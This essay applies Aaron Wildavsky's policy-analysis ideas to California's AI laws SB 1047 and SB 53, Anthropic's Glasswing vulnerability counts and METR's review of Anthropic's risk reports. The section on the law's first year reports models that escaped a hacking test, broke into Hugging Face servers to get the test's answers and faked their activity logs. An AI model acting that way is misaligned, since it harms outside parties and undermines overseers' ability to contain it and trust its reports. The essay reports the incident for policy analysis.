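# Aaron Wildavsky's "Speaking Truth to Power" and the Craft of AI Policy Analysis

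## The book, its title and its idea of policy analysis

*Speaking Truth to Power* is a 1979 book on policy analysis by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Policy analysis means working out what a government or another organization could do about a problem, and persuading the people who would have to act. Wildavsky treated it as a craft at least as much as a science, and he filled much of the book with cases on medical costs, school reform, pollution in the Delaware River, tax relief for charity, and how the city of Oakland distributes its streets and libraries. The American edition is subtitled *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*. Macmillan's British edition used only the subtitle as its title, as does the 2018 reissue, which has a new introduction by the political scientist B. Guy Peters.

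Wildavsky (1930–1993) came to policy analysis from the study of government budgets. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), he explained why American federal budgets change so little from year to year and found this more sensible than it first appears. No one can weigh every item in a national budget against every other, so officials rely on rules of thumb, and because they make a new budget each year, they can correct one year's errors in the next. Peters (2018), in his introduction to *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*, treats this work as central to Wildavsky's contribution. It also influenced the later book. Wildavsky suggests that his study of budgeting, where politics and economics are hard to separate, may explain why he refuses to reduce one to the other.

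Wildavsky was also the founding dean of Berkeley's public policy school, and the book grew out of that job. He had to devise a curriculum, and he could draw on one to two hundred analyses a year by students and colleagues.

Wildavsky had to make sense of disappointment with government programs. In the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programs had committed the federal government to reducing poverty, improving schools and widening access to medical care, and the first schools of public policy opened largely in response. By the late 1970s much of the confidence behind these efforts had gone. Wildavsky opens the first part of the book with a speech by Henry Aaron, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, who gave three reasons for the change. First, Vietnam and the resignations of Vice President Agnew and President Nixon had destroyed the presumption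 that government action is a force for good. Second, the civil rights coalition had won its laws and then split between people who wanted a fair process and people who wanted equal results. Third, the experts no longer agreed on what caused poverty and unemployment, or on what would cure them.

Wildavsky responded by changing the standard of success. He argued that societies exchange their problems for others rather than getting rid of them, because every large program creates difficulties of its own. As he put it, "Policies don't succeed so much as they are succeeded." He therefore judged a government by how well it detects and corrects its errors, and by whether it learns more from today's errors than it did from yesterday's. This standard is lower than the one the Great Society set for itself, but a government could meet it.

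### Three tensions

The first three parts of the book each deal with a tension between two things, and the fourth applies the results to particular policies.

"Speaking Truth to Power" begins with resources and objectives. Officials who look only at resources will count effort, such as money spent or teachers hired, while those who look only at objectives will count wishes. Wildavsky thought both habits irrational because he saw rationality as a matter of relating what people want to what they can get. He therefore advised comparing programs, meaning concrete plans that join resources to objectives, and insisted that a difficulty becomes a problem only when someone attaches a solution that a specific organization could carry out.

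His example is the record of the 1960s and 1970s. Spending on social welfare had doubled since 1960 and overtaken defense spending, which stayed level, but rates of reading, crime and health hardly changed. Wildavsky concluded that government knew how to reallocate money but not how to change the behavior of millions of people. The first claim is solid, but the second needs more support than he offers in this summary. A flat crime rate is weak evidence that a program failed, because crime might have risen without it.

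The second part sets interaction against cogitation. In cogitation, experts think out an answer as if society had a single mind. In interaction, people bargain, vote and trade, and the outcome is whatever emerges. Wildavsky finds the same contrast in two economic doctrines. According to the doctrine of opportunity cost, the cost of anything is the value of what one gives up to get it, so the people making the choices set the values. The other doctrine concerns merit wants, which are things an authority thinks people ought to have, whatever they would choose for themselves. Wildavsky joked that the first doctrine was about cabbages and the second about philosopher kings. He saw a political dispute over who should rule behind the economic one.

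Wildavsky openly took a side in that dispute, and he titled one chapter "A Bias Toward Federalism". But he did not treat interaction as the only source of good sense, and Peters notes that he rejected claims to rationality for both politics and planning.

The third part is about the tension between dogma and skepticism. Analysts are supposed to doubt, and Wildavsky's ideal is the self-evaluating organization, which continually tests its own programs. But nobody can doubt everything at once and still act. Wildavsky hypothesizes that President Jimmy Carter, for example, was skeptical about the content of public policies but dogmatic about the administrative procedures for arriving at them. Carter would give up a particular policy more readily than his faith in comprehensive planning. Wildavsky concludes in *Skepticism and Dogma in the White House* that people have to choose what to be skeptical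 about. Demanding precision is a sound method, for example, but not a suitable response to a loved one who asks "How are you?"

### Where the title comes from

Early Quakers almost certainly did not coin the phrase "speak truth to power", though many people believe they did. Peters repeats the belief in a note to his introduction, where he credits the Society of Friends in the seventeenth century.

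The belief owes much to *Speak Truth to Power: A Quaker Search for an Alternative to Violence*, a 1955 pamphlet on international conflict from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief and peace organization. The pamphlet attributes its title to a charge given to Quakers in the eighteenth century (Peters mistakenly gives the seventeenth). But *The History of “Speaking Truth to Power”* (Skinner, 2025) reports that no one has found the phrase in the writings of George Fox, the founder of Quakerism, or of any other early Quaker.

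The civil rights activist Bayard Rustin, who co-wrote the pamphlet, had used the phrase thirteen years earlier. In August 1942 he heard that his Quaker meeting in Manhattan was considering a proposal to offer hospitality to American military personnel, and he wrote to object. He told the meeting that the primary function of a religious society was to "speak truth to power", and that the truth was that war is wrong. Daily Quaker's *The Primary Function of a Religious Society* reprints the passage from an account by the historian John D'Emilio. The 1955 pamphlet did not carry Rustin's name. According to Aiken's *When Not to Speak Truth to Power* (2017), he and his co-authors removed it because police had arrested him in 1953 on charges of committing a homosexual act.

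Rustin credited the phrase to a speech by Patrick Malin, an economist at Swarthmore College. Aiken doubts that Malin ever used those exact words and concludes that Rustin was apparently the first to do so, but the phrase was in print by 1923. In a biography of the Victorian reformer Anthony Ashley-Cooper published that year, J. L. and Barbara Hammond described him as "a prophet speaking truth to power in its selfishness and sloth". The missionary Sherwood Eddy quoted that description in the appendix to a 1926 book, and Skinner found that Malin had been Eddy's private secretary in the 1920s and had helped him revise the book. So Malin very probably knew the phrase, and Rustin may have remembered its source correctly.

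Still earlier, in a letter that seems to date from the 1820s, the painter Benjamin Robert Haydon blamed his misfortunes partly on having "told truth to power". Goranson (2012), in *Speak (the) truth to power (quasi-precursors)*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, quotes a Dublin pamphlet of 1748 whose author, under the pen name Helvidius Priscus, finds it strange that men should tremble at the thought "of speaking Truth to Power". The pamphlet arose from a fight in the city's government between the aldermen, who represented the rich, and a common council of tradesmen and guilds. Goranson thought it unlikely that the Quakers of the 1950s had read it, and nobody has shown a line of descent from Dublin to Rustin, so different people may have come up with the phrase independently.

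### What the phrase means in the book

Rustin was a pacifist who objected to cooperating with a government at war, whereas Wildavsky's analyst may well work for that government. This changes what "speaking truth to power" can mean.

Peters gives the plainest account of it. Politicians and interest groups, he writes, are enthusiasts who oversell their projects, partly to win support and partly because they sincerely believe they have found the solution. The analyst brings skepticism and some restraint, and tries to make the enthusiasts consider what their ideas would cost and what effects they would have, including unintended ones. On this reading, "power" is whoever has the authority to adopt a program, and "truth" is a sober estimate of what the program would do. Radin (1997), in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, places Wildavsky among writers who imagined advice as passing between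 two people, the adviser and the decisionmaker. Such advice would probably be given in private. The phrase was much less common in 1979 than it is now. Present-day readers are likely to think first of whistleblowers and protesters, but in this sense it applies only by extension to an employee who dissents publicly.

A chapter that Wildavsky wrote with his student David Good illustrates the kind of truth he had in mind. American taxpayers could deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income, which made giving cheapest for people in the highest tax brackets. The richest donors, 1 percent of all contributors, gave $1.7 billion, or 14 percent of the total, but received 39 percent of the tax relief, about $1.3 billion. Their gifts therefore cost them only around half a billion dollars. The chapter then proposes replacing the deduction with a bonus paid at the same percentage on everyone's contributions,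 and examines whether charities would still receive as much. It thus gives supporters of the deduction an alternative to consider as well as an unwelcome criticism.

Wildavsky did not claim that analysts possess much truth. He wrote that his generation knew more about what to avoid than about what to do, but still had to act. He treats solutions as hypotheses in the final chapter, "Analysis as Craft", which ends with a section headed "Speaking Truth to Power".

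### "Making sense together"

The Dutch policy scholar Robert Hoppe wanted his field to move on from the phrase "speaking truth to power." In *Policy analysis, science and politics*, Hoppe (1999) proposed "making sense together" as a better description of what analysts should do. He argues from the failures of earlier analysts who had claimed to know better than practitioners. Some based the claim on techniques such as cost-benefit analysis, but critics showed that these techniques disguised political assumptions as technicalities. Others relied on causal laws of human behavior, which can stop holding once people learn about them. A third group wanted to run policies as controlled experiments. Hoppe respects the experimenters most, but he thinks an experiment can only help to choose between rival causal hypotheses. It is of little use for deciding whether the problem has been framed properly,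 and people with different frames will read the same result differently.

Hoppe would therefore have analysts spend less time supporting government decisions and more time improving public debate. They would act a little like market inspectors, checking that ideas are exchanged fairly. They would also look for points on which citizens, officials and experts could agree, and try to keep them talking where agreement is out of reach.

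This criticism has force against Wildavsky's slogan but mostly misses his book, which is a good deal less technocratic. In his article, Hoppe places Wildavsky beside Charles Lindblom, the theorist of "muddling through", rather than with the technocrats. He describes Wildavsky's kind of analysis as a balancing act in which the analyst helps politicians and citizens find a practical middle ground within the three tensions. Hoppe does use Wildavsky's "aphorism" to sum up the early belief that analysts could confine themselves to scientific knowledge, but only in a later chapter, *Making policy analysis doable and reflexive*. The aphorism suits that belief, but Wildavsky is unlikely to have held it. He gave a whole part of his book to the merits of bargaining and exchange, and he wrote in the chapter on citizens as analysts that policy analysts should be advocates of citizen participation whatever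 else they may be.

Hoppe's complaint is that Wildavsky trusted interaction too much. An analyst who accepts the ordinary give and take of politics as a check on error also accepts its biases, including the absence of people who never got to take part. Hoppe reports a sharper version from the planning theorist John Forester, who blamed Wildavsky for failing to separate interaction that teaches citizens something from interaction that does not. Forester still tried to strengthen Wildavsky's approach. In *The Policy Analysis-Critical Theory Affair*, he drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose account of communication he thought could give concrete content to Wildavsky's "interactions".

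This objection is persuasive, and Wildavsky seems to have eventually accepted part of it. According to Hoppe, he lost faith in pluralist politics as a safety net at the start of the 1980s because he was worried by widening ideological divisions among American political elites, and he turned to studying political cultures to understand those divisions.

This does not mean that "making sense together" can replace "speaking truth to power." In the charity case, the 39 percent is a matter of arithmetic, and discussion among the parties would not change it. The donors who gained most had little reason to bring it up, so somebody had to calculate it and show it to people who might have preferred not to see it. But a donor who regards untaxed income as his own money will deny that the deduction is a government subsidy, and more calculation will not settle that disagreement. There the analyst needs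 the kind of argument that Hoppe describes.

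## How an analyst turns a difficulty into a solvable problem

Wildavsky used the word "problem" more narrowly than most people do. In *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not*, the first chapter of the book, he says his inability to go to Mars is a longing, not a problem, because he can do nothing about it. It would become a problem only if he had a solution and an organization with some incentive to carry it out. So analysts create problems, rather than finding them ready-made, by connecting what people want with what a particular organization could do.

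Wildavsky's method is not a checklist, but his definition implies an order of work:

1. State the difficulty.
2. Name an organization that could act on it.
3. Propose a program that the organization could carry out.
4. Let resources and objectives adjust to each other. If the resources fall short, find more or want less.
5. Treat the program as a hypothesis, and look for signs that it is wrong.
6. Persuade the people who have to act.

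In practice, analysts don't follow these steps strictly in order. An analyst who learns at the last step that the governor will say no has to go back to the third step.

Wildavsky divides this work between art and craft. Discovery is mostly art, because the analyst must find a new way of looking at the difficulty and something to do about it. Justification is mostly craft, because the analyst must convince other people that the proposal is feasible and desirable. Each depends on the other, since reframing a difficulty changes which facts will persuade. Wildavsky also separates craft from technique. A craftsman lets a constraint, such as a small budget, direct the search for a solution instead of ending it. He had modest hopes that people would act on the results, and envied doctors because patients follow their advice as much as half the time.

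### California's two AI bills

Wildavsky's steps fit California's AI legislation well, because the legislature took up the same difficulty twice in two years and defined it as a different problem each time. He died long before the legislation was written, and nothing suggests that its drafters had him in mind.

The difficulty was that the most powerful AI models might help people build weapons or attack infrastructure, or might do great damage on their own, and few people outside the companies could judge how close the models were to being able to do so. State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent these harms. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a large model, keep the ability to shut it down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

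Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

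Newsom then asked a group of experts for a framework. Their June 2025 report recommended that California "trust but verify". They argued that the companies know the most about their models, so the state should make them disclose what they know and should collect reports of things going wrong. They cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. In its analysis of the next bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the legislature's position as an "evidence dilemma": rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

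Wiener built his second bill, SB 53, around the experts' recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the text of the new law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reprints.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
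| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses the content, then must publish and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown ability | Mandatory | Absent |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Absent |
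| Incident reports | Include near misses | Mostly limited to actual harm |
| State bodies | Attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first offense would always have exceeded $10 million. SB 53 cut that maximum at least tenfold but kept the computing threshold, the published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster.

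California had few people who could judge whether a model was safe to release, and under SB 1047 the state would have had to build that capacity through the board and the auditors. SB 53 fits the objective to the available resources. The large developers, who have the expertise, write their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that the developers use internally. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. All of these organizations already existed, and the state mostly has to receive documents and go to court.

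The program also contains the hypothesis that the law will generate evidence for later policies, which is how *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes its purpose. If the hypothesis is right, California should learn about dangers early enough to legislate against them. The report favors the approach, which is unsurprising because one of its authors had co-led the governor's expert group.

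Wiener still had to persuade Newsom, who had vetoed his last bill, and he did so largely by using the recommendations of the governor's own experts. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, ties the new provisions to those recommendations. SB 53 took art to redefine the problem as the state's ignorance and craft to support that definition with evidence the governor had asked for.

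### The odds of carrying out a program

A program that needs fewer people to agree is also more likely to be carried out. Jeffrey Pressman and Wildavsky showed this with arithmetic in *Implementation* (1973), their study of a federal program to create jobs in Oakland. They counted 70 agreements the program needed. If the agreements are independent and each has probability *p*, the probability of getting all of them is *p*^70. That is about 49 percent when *p* is 99 percent, about 3 percent when *p* is 95 percent, and about 0.06 percent when *p* is 90 percent. A program can therefore fail even when nearly everyone involved is inclined to support it.

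Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that real agreements are not independent and that officials can try again after a refusal. An agency has more reason to join once several others have. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, a second attempt raises the chance of winning a given agreement to 99 percent and the chance of winning all 70 to 49 percent. A third attempt raises the chance of winning all 70 to 93 percent.

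Bowen's correction makes the model much more realistic, but a second attempt helps less when the person refusing has a settled objection. SB 53 was a second attempt, and Wiener succeeded by changing the proposal rather than repeating it.

The arithmetic also points to a weakness in SB 53, which was easier to start than SB 1047 would have been but will probably be harder to adjust. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model each year, with the new board's approval. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, which both houses and the governor would have to accept.

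### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public dispute over it came in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its framework. That defense shows a drawback of letting companies write their own standards, because a vaguely worded framework is hard to violate.

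A more serious test came in July. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a hearing paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of two models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or disabled. The models found an unknown flaw in the system that connected their test environment to the internet, escaped, and inferred that the answers to the evaluation might be on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between July 9 and July 13, they carried out 17,600 hacking actions and got into parts of Hugging Face's servers.

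SB 53, a law designed to gather evidence about AI risks, did not require OpenAI to report this attack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. This fits the attack more closely, since the research nonprofit METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But it excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and lawyers could dispute whether a test of hacking skill is designed to elicit false logs. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

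SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, including through a model that acts on its own without a user's request. Wiener told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that he believes this definition would have covered the attack. The bill's text supports him, although a duty to report the attack would not by itself have prevented it.

Wildavsky would have expected something like this. Even policies that work replace old problems with new ones, which is known as problem succession. Federal health insurance for the old and the poor gave millions of Americans better access to doctors, but the added demand helped drive up medical costs, which then became a problem for government. His Law of Large Solutions adds that big difficulties lead to big programs, and that a big enough program becomes a main cause of whatever government has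 to deal with next. Newsom made a smaller version of this argument in his veto message, where he feared that SB 1047 would give the public a false sense of security. That worry also applies to SB 53, since the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

The gap in incident reporting was a problem in Wildavsky's sense from the start, because the solution was obvious and the legislature could carry it out. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that even OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In September Newsom signed two bills on AI audits and ordered state agencies to recommend, by November 16, policies on mandatory verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics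 AI Safety Overview* that neither audit law requires developers to undergo audits. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors that starts in 2029.

SB 53's own process for correcting errors would not have exposed the gap. The Department of Technology must review three definitions every year, but these only determine which models and companies the law covers, and the definition of an incident is not one of them.

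Enforcement has been limited. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, published on October 2. As of late 2026, he does not appear to have won any penalties under SB 53.

### Retreat or rout?

The book's second chapter, *Strategic Retreat on Objectives*, is about governments that replace goals they cannot meet with goals they can. Wildavsky treats this as a way of learning from failure. He also asks whether people change what they want by thinking alone or by dealing with one another. California's legislators changed what they wanted mostly by dealing with one another, through a veto, an expert group and a lot of lobbying.

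The result could be called a rout. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the tech industry's lobbying weakened SB 53. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, to satisfy opponents, legislators removed audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to require actual harm.

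Newsom's stated objections explain little of this. He had complained that SB 1047 singled out models by size, yet SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. It also applies regardless of whether anyone uses a model in a high-risk setting. SB 53 mainly changed how much the law requires of large developers, which suggests that SB 1047's requirements were the real obstacle.

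Still, Wiener's side kept enough to make further gains. Large developers are now legally required to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which were previously only promises. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. By autumn 2026, Newsom's agencies were studying kill switches and mandatory verification, similar to the shutdown and audit provisions he had vetoed.

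Giving up audits and the ban on risky releases was a strategic retreat, because it was consistent with the new aim of gathering evidence. But giving up reports of near misses went against that aim, since near misses are some of the best evidence there is.

### When the first error could be the last

Wildavsky's method assumes that people will survive their mistakes and learn from them. If the first serious error with a new technology could kill millions of people, correcting it afterward is not enough. His requirement that a problem be solvable is also a concern. If nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than its makers, that is by his definition a difficulty and not yet a problem, like the trip to Mars. An analyst might drop it and work on incident forms instead, because an agency can process those.

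Wildavsky was aware of the first point. In a note to his chapter on the self-evaluating organization, he calls defense policy "an exception of a kind", because the purpose of analysis there is to avoid testing the critical hypotheses. After a nuclear war, he writes, "evaluators may not be around to revise their analyses." The note cites his 1965 article on defense studies, so he had probably known of the exception for years. But he did not work out what it means for the rest of his method.

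The best reply starts with defense analysts, who cannot run a nuclear war as an experiment but can find out whether a radar system gives false alarms and whether orders reach the people who need them. Governments can learn about AI in the same way, from failures well short of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, but it showed that two models would break out of a test and attack a real company to get the test's answers. Anyone who fears an uncorrectable error should want to hear about errors like this one first. Although SB 1047 was the more ambitious bill, it followed Wildavsky's advice on this point better than SB 53 does.

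Requiring a problem to be solvable also excludes less than it seems, because an analyst can often find a solvable problem within an unsolvable difficulty. No agency can carry out an instruction to prevent AI catastrophe, but a company can maintain the ability to shut down its models, and an auditor can check every year that it has done so. SB 1047 contained both measures, and they did not fail for lack of an organization able to carry them out. In California, the demand for evidence was a bigger obstacle than the demand for solutions. Newsom wanted more evidence, and eight members of Congress had written to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical".

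The reply works only if small failures resemble large ones and people can see the small ones. Models that falsify their own logs make them harder to see. A model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would produce no near misses, so a government worried about this would have to act before the first incident, based on theory and laboratory tests.

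## Why organizations misjudge their own work

A small failure does little good unless someone corrects what caused it. In his first chapter, Wildavsky examines why many organizations collect a lot of data about themselves but correct very little. He reviews the management systems that American government adopted in the 1960s and 1970s to make itself more rational. In his view, they failed because their designers paid too little attention to who would use the data, for what decision, and whether those people had any reason to want it.

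### Schedules, goals and indicators

PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, is a scheduling method that the US Navy developed in the late 1950s for Polaris, its submarine-launched nuclear missile. Planners draw a project as a network of tasks and look for the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest and so sets the earliest finishing date. For each task, engineers estimate an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. The expected time is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6, so a task with estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks has an expected time of 7 weeks.

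The people who make the estimates have a stake in them. A contractor who expects blame for delays can raise his most likely time from 6 weeks to 9, and the schedule will allow him 9 weeks instead of 7. A contractor who wants to win the work can lower his estimates. The formula allows for uncertainty, but it can't remove a bias that affects all three estimates.

Polaris's early finish made PERT famous. Wildavsky thought the program had used PERT largely to keep outsiders away. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky took a similar view in his 1972 history of Polaris. He argued that Congress and rival offices left the program alone because its charts and computers convinced them that the managers had everything under control. This may well have been good for the missile, but managers of a failing program could have used PERT the same way.

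Under management by objectives, managers and their subordinates agree on goals and later compare the results with those goals. The Nixon administration brought the system into federal agencies in 1973, and the agencies wrote long lists of goals. Wildavsky saw these lists as a way of avoiding choices. An agency can seldom afford more than the first few items, so it has to decide what to give up, but officials can write a long list without making that decision.

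Social indicators are statistics on conditions such as crime, infant mortality and reading ability. Their advocates hoped they would guide social policy as unemployment figures guide economic policy. But a school board that learns that reading scores have fallen still doesn't know why children are reading badly or which of its programs to change. It may also be tempted to raise the scores at the expense of everything else, which illustrates Wildavsky's Law that any single indicator can be maximized if all the others are ignored.

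If a police chief moves every detective to car theft, car theft will probably fall, but burglars will have more success. The chief's figure for car theft may still be accurate, so this problem differs from the better-known Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

### Counting software flaws

Wildavsky's Law applies well to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, launched in April 2026. The project gives selected organizations access to a powerful model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports the security flaws it finds to the people who maintain the code.

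VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had counted by November 2 with the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. In the preceding eight weeks, the totals had grown by 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. The ledger covers only 7,349 of the findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger entries not marked as fixed: 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

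The number of findings is easy to raise because AI does the finding, but people still have to check each one and write the fix. Anthropic acknowledged this in October in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which reported that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. That moves the checking to the maintainers, who may gain little from it. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine left to assess.

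VulnCheck's preferred figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's, though. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German trade site, compares VulnCheck's count of 217 with Anthropic's own dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. That would be about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported, compared with 4 percent on VulnCheck's count. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest because it sells vulnerability data.

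Even on the more generous count, almost nine in ten of the reported flaws have no published fix. Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of its findings are genuine, but that rate measures how well the model finds flaws, and software becomes safer only when someone repairs them. KIberblick also notes that the rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms checked, and that it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as genuine.

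### The self-evaluating organization

Wildavsky thought the main obstacle to evaluation was the nature of organizations, so better indicators would not have satisfied him. In a 1972 article that became a chapter of the book, he imagined a self-evaluating organization whose leaders have no attachment to its current programs or goals. Most organizations are nothing like this, and he concluded that evaluation and organization are somewhat contradictory, because an organization depends on commitment and stable routines, while an evaluator has to doubt its programs and propose changes.

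Suppose an evaluator finds that a job-training program does nothing for its trainees. The instructors may lose their jobs, and the manager may lose part of her budget. The legislators who defended the program will look foolish, and staff who believed in it will feel betrayed by a colleague. The people who would benefit from a better program may not know it, so they are unlikely to lobby for one.

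Replacing a failing program imposes a loss on someone. If the people who run the program bear all of it, they have a strong reason to hide the failure. The organization can protect them, for example by promising them other work, but it then has less money for the replacement.

Evaluators also need trust, because the managers they assess hold most of the information and can be slow or selective in sharing it. They need power too, because a finding changes nothing until someone with authority acts on it. Trust and power are hard to combine, since few managers will confide in an evaluator who can close their program, but an evaluator without that power is easy to ignore. Wildavsky's final, modest recommendation was to do a little more evaluation rather than a little less.

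For three decades, scholars accepted this account mostly because it sounded right. Boyne, Gould-Williams and colleagues (2004), in *Toward the Self-Evaluating Organization*, carried out the first statistical test of it, when British law required local authorities to review their own services regularly. They drew six possible influences from Wildavsky's argument, which together explained 46 percent of the variation in self-evaluation among the public organizations they studied. Organizations evaluated themselves more where leaders supported the work and employees took part in it, and less where more of their sub-units were evaluating themselves at the same time.

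All three results fit Wildavsky's account. Support from leaders gives evaluators power, and involving employees plausibly builds trust. The result for sub-units is the most interesting because it supports his claim that nobody can doubt everything at once and still act.

Because the test is a survey, officials may rate their own organization's self-evaluation too favorably, which is close to the fault under study. The correlations also don't establish cause and effect. Leaders may support evaluation, and employees may join in, because it has been painless so far. More than half of the variation remains unexplained. Also, an organization can evaluate itself a great deal without correcting anything.

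### An AI company assesses itself

Boyne and colleagues studied public bodies, but Wildavsky and his co-author Jeanne Nienaber meant the model to cover all "ordinary, everyday" organizations. An AI company that assesses the risks of its own models faces a severe form of the conflict he described. A finding of high risk could delay a product, which would hurt the assessors' colleagues and the company's investors, while most of the benefit would go to the public.

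Anthropic's risk reports, for example, cover AI that speeds up AI research, among other risks. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix the problems in each new model. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviews these reports from outside. In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about this risk in its February report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

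The next report came in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

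Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the company's uncertainty, which made the result more reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

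METR published that review on November 5, together with a larger study of its own. Over eleven weeks from August 12, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

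Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

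This study doesn't refute the wording of the August report. Anthropic's claim was only about the speed that AI adds to research, whereas METR's headline figure covers acceleration from every cause. On a simple reading, if AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times, which is still "not yet" a factor of 2. What Anthropic had written in private is stronger evidence against the August wording.

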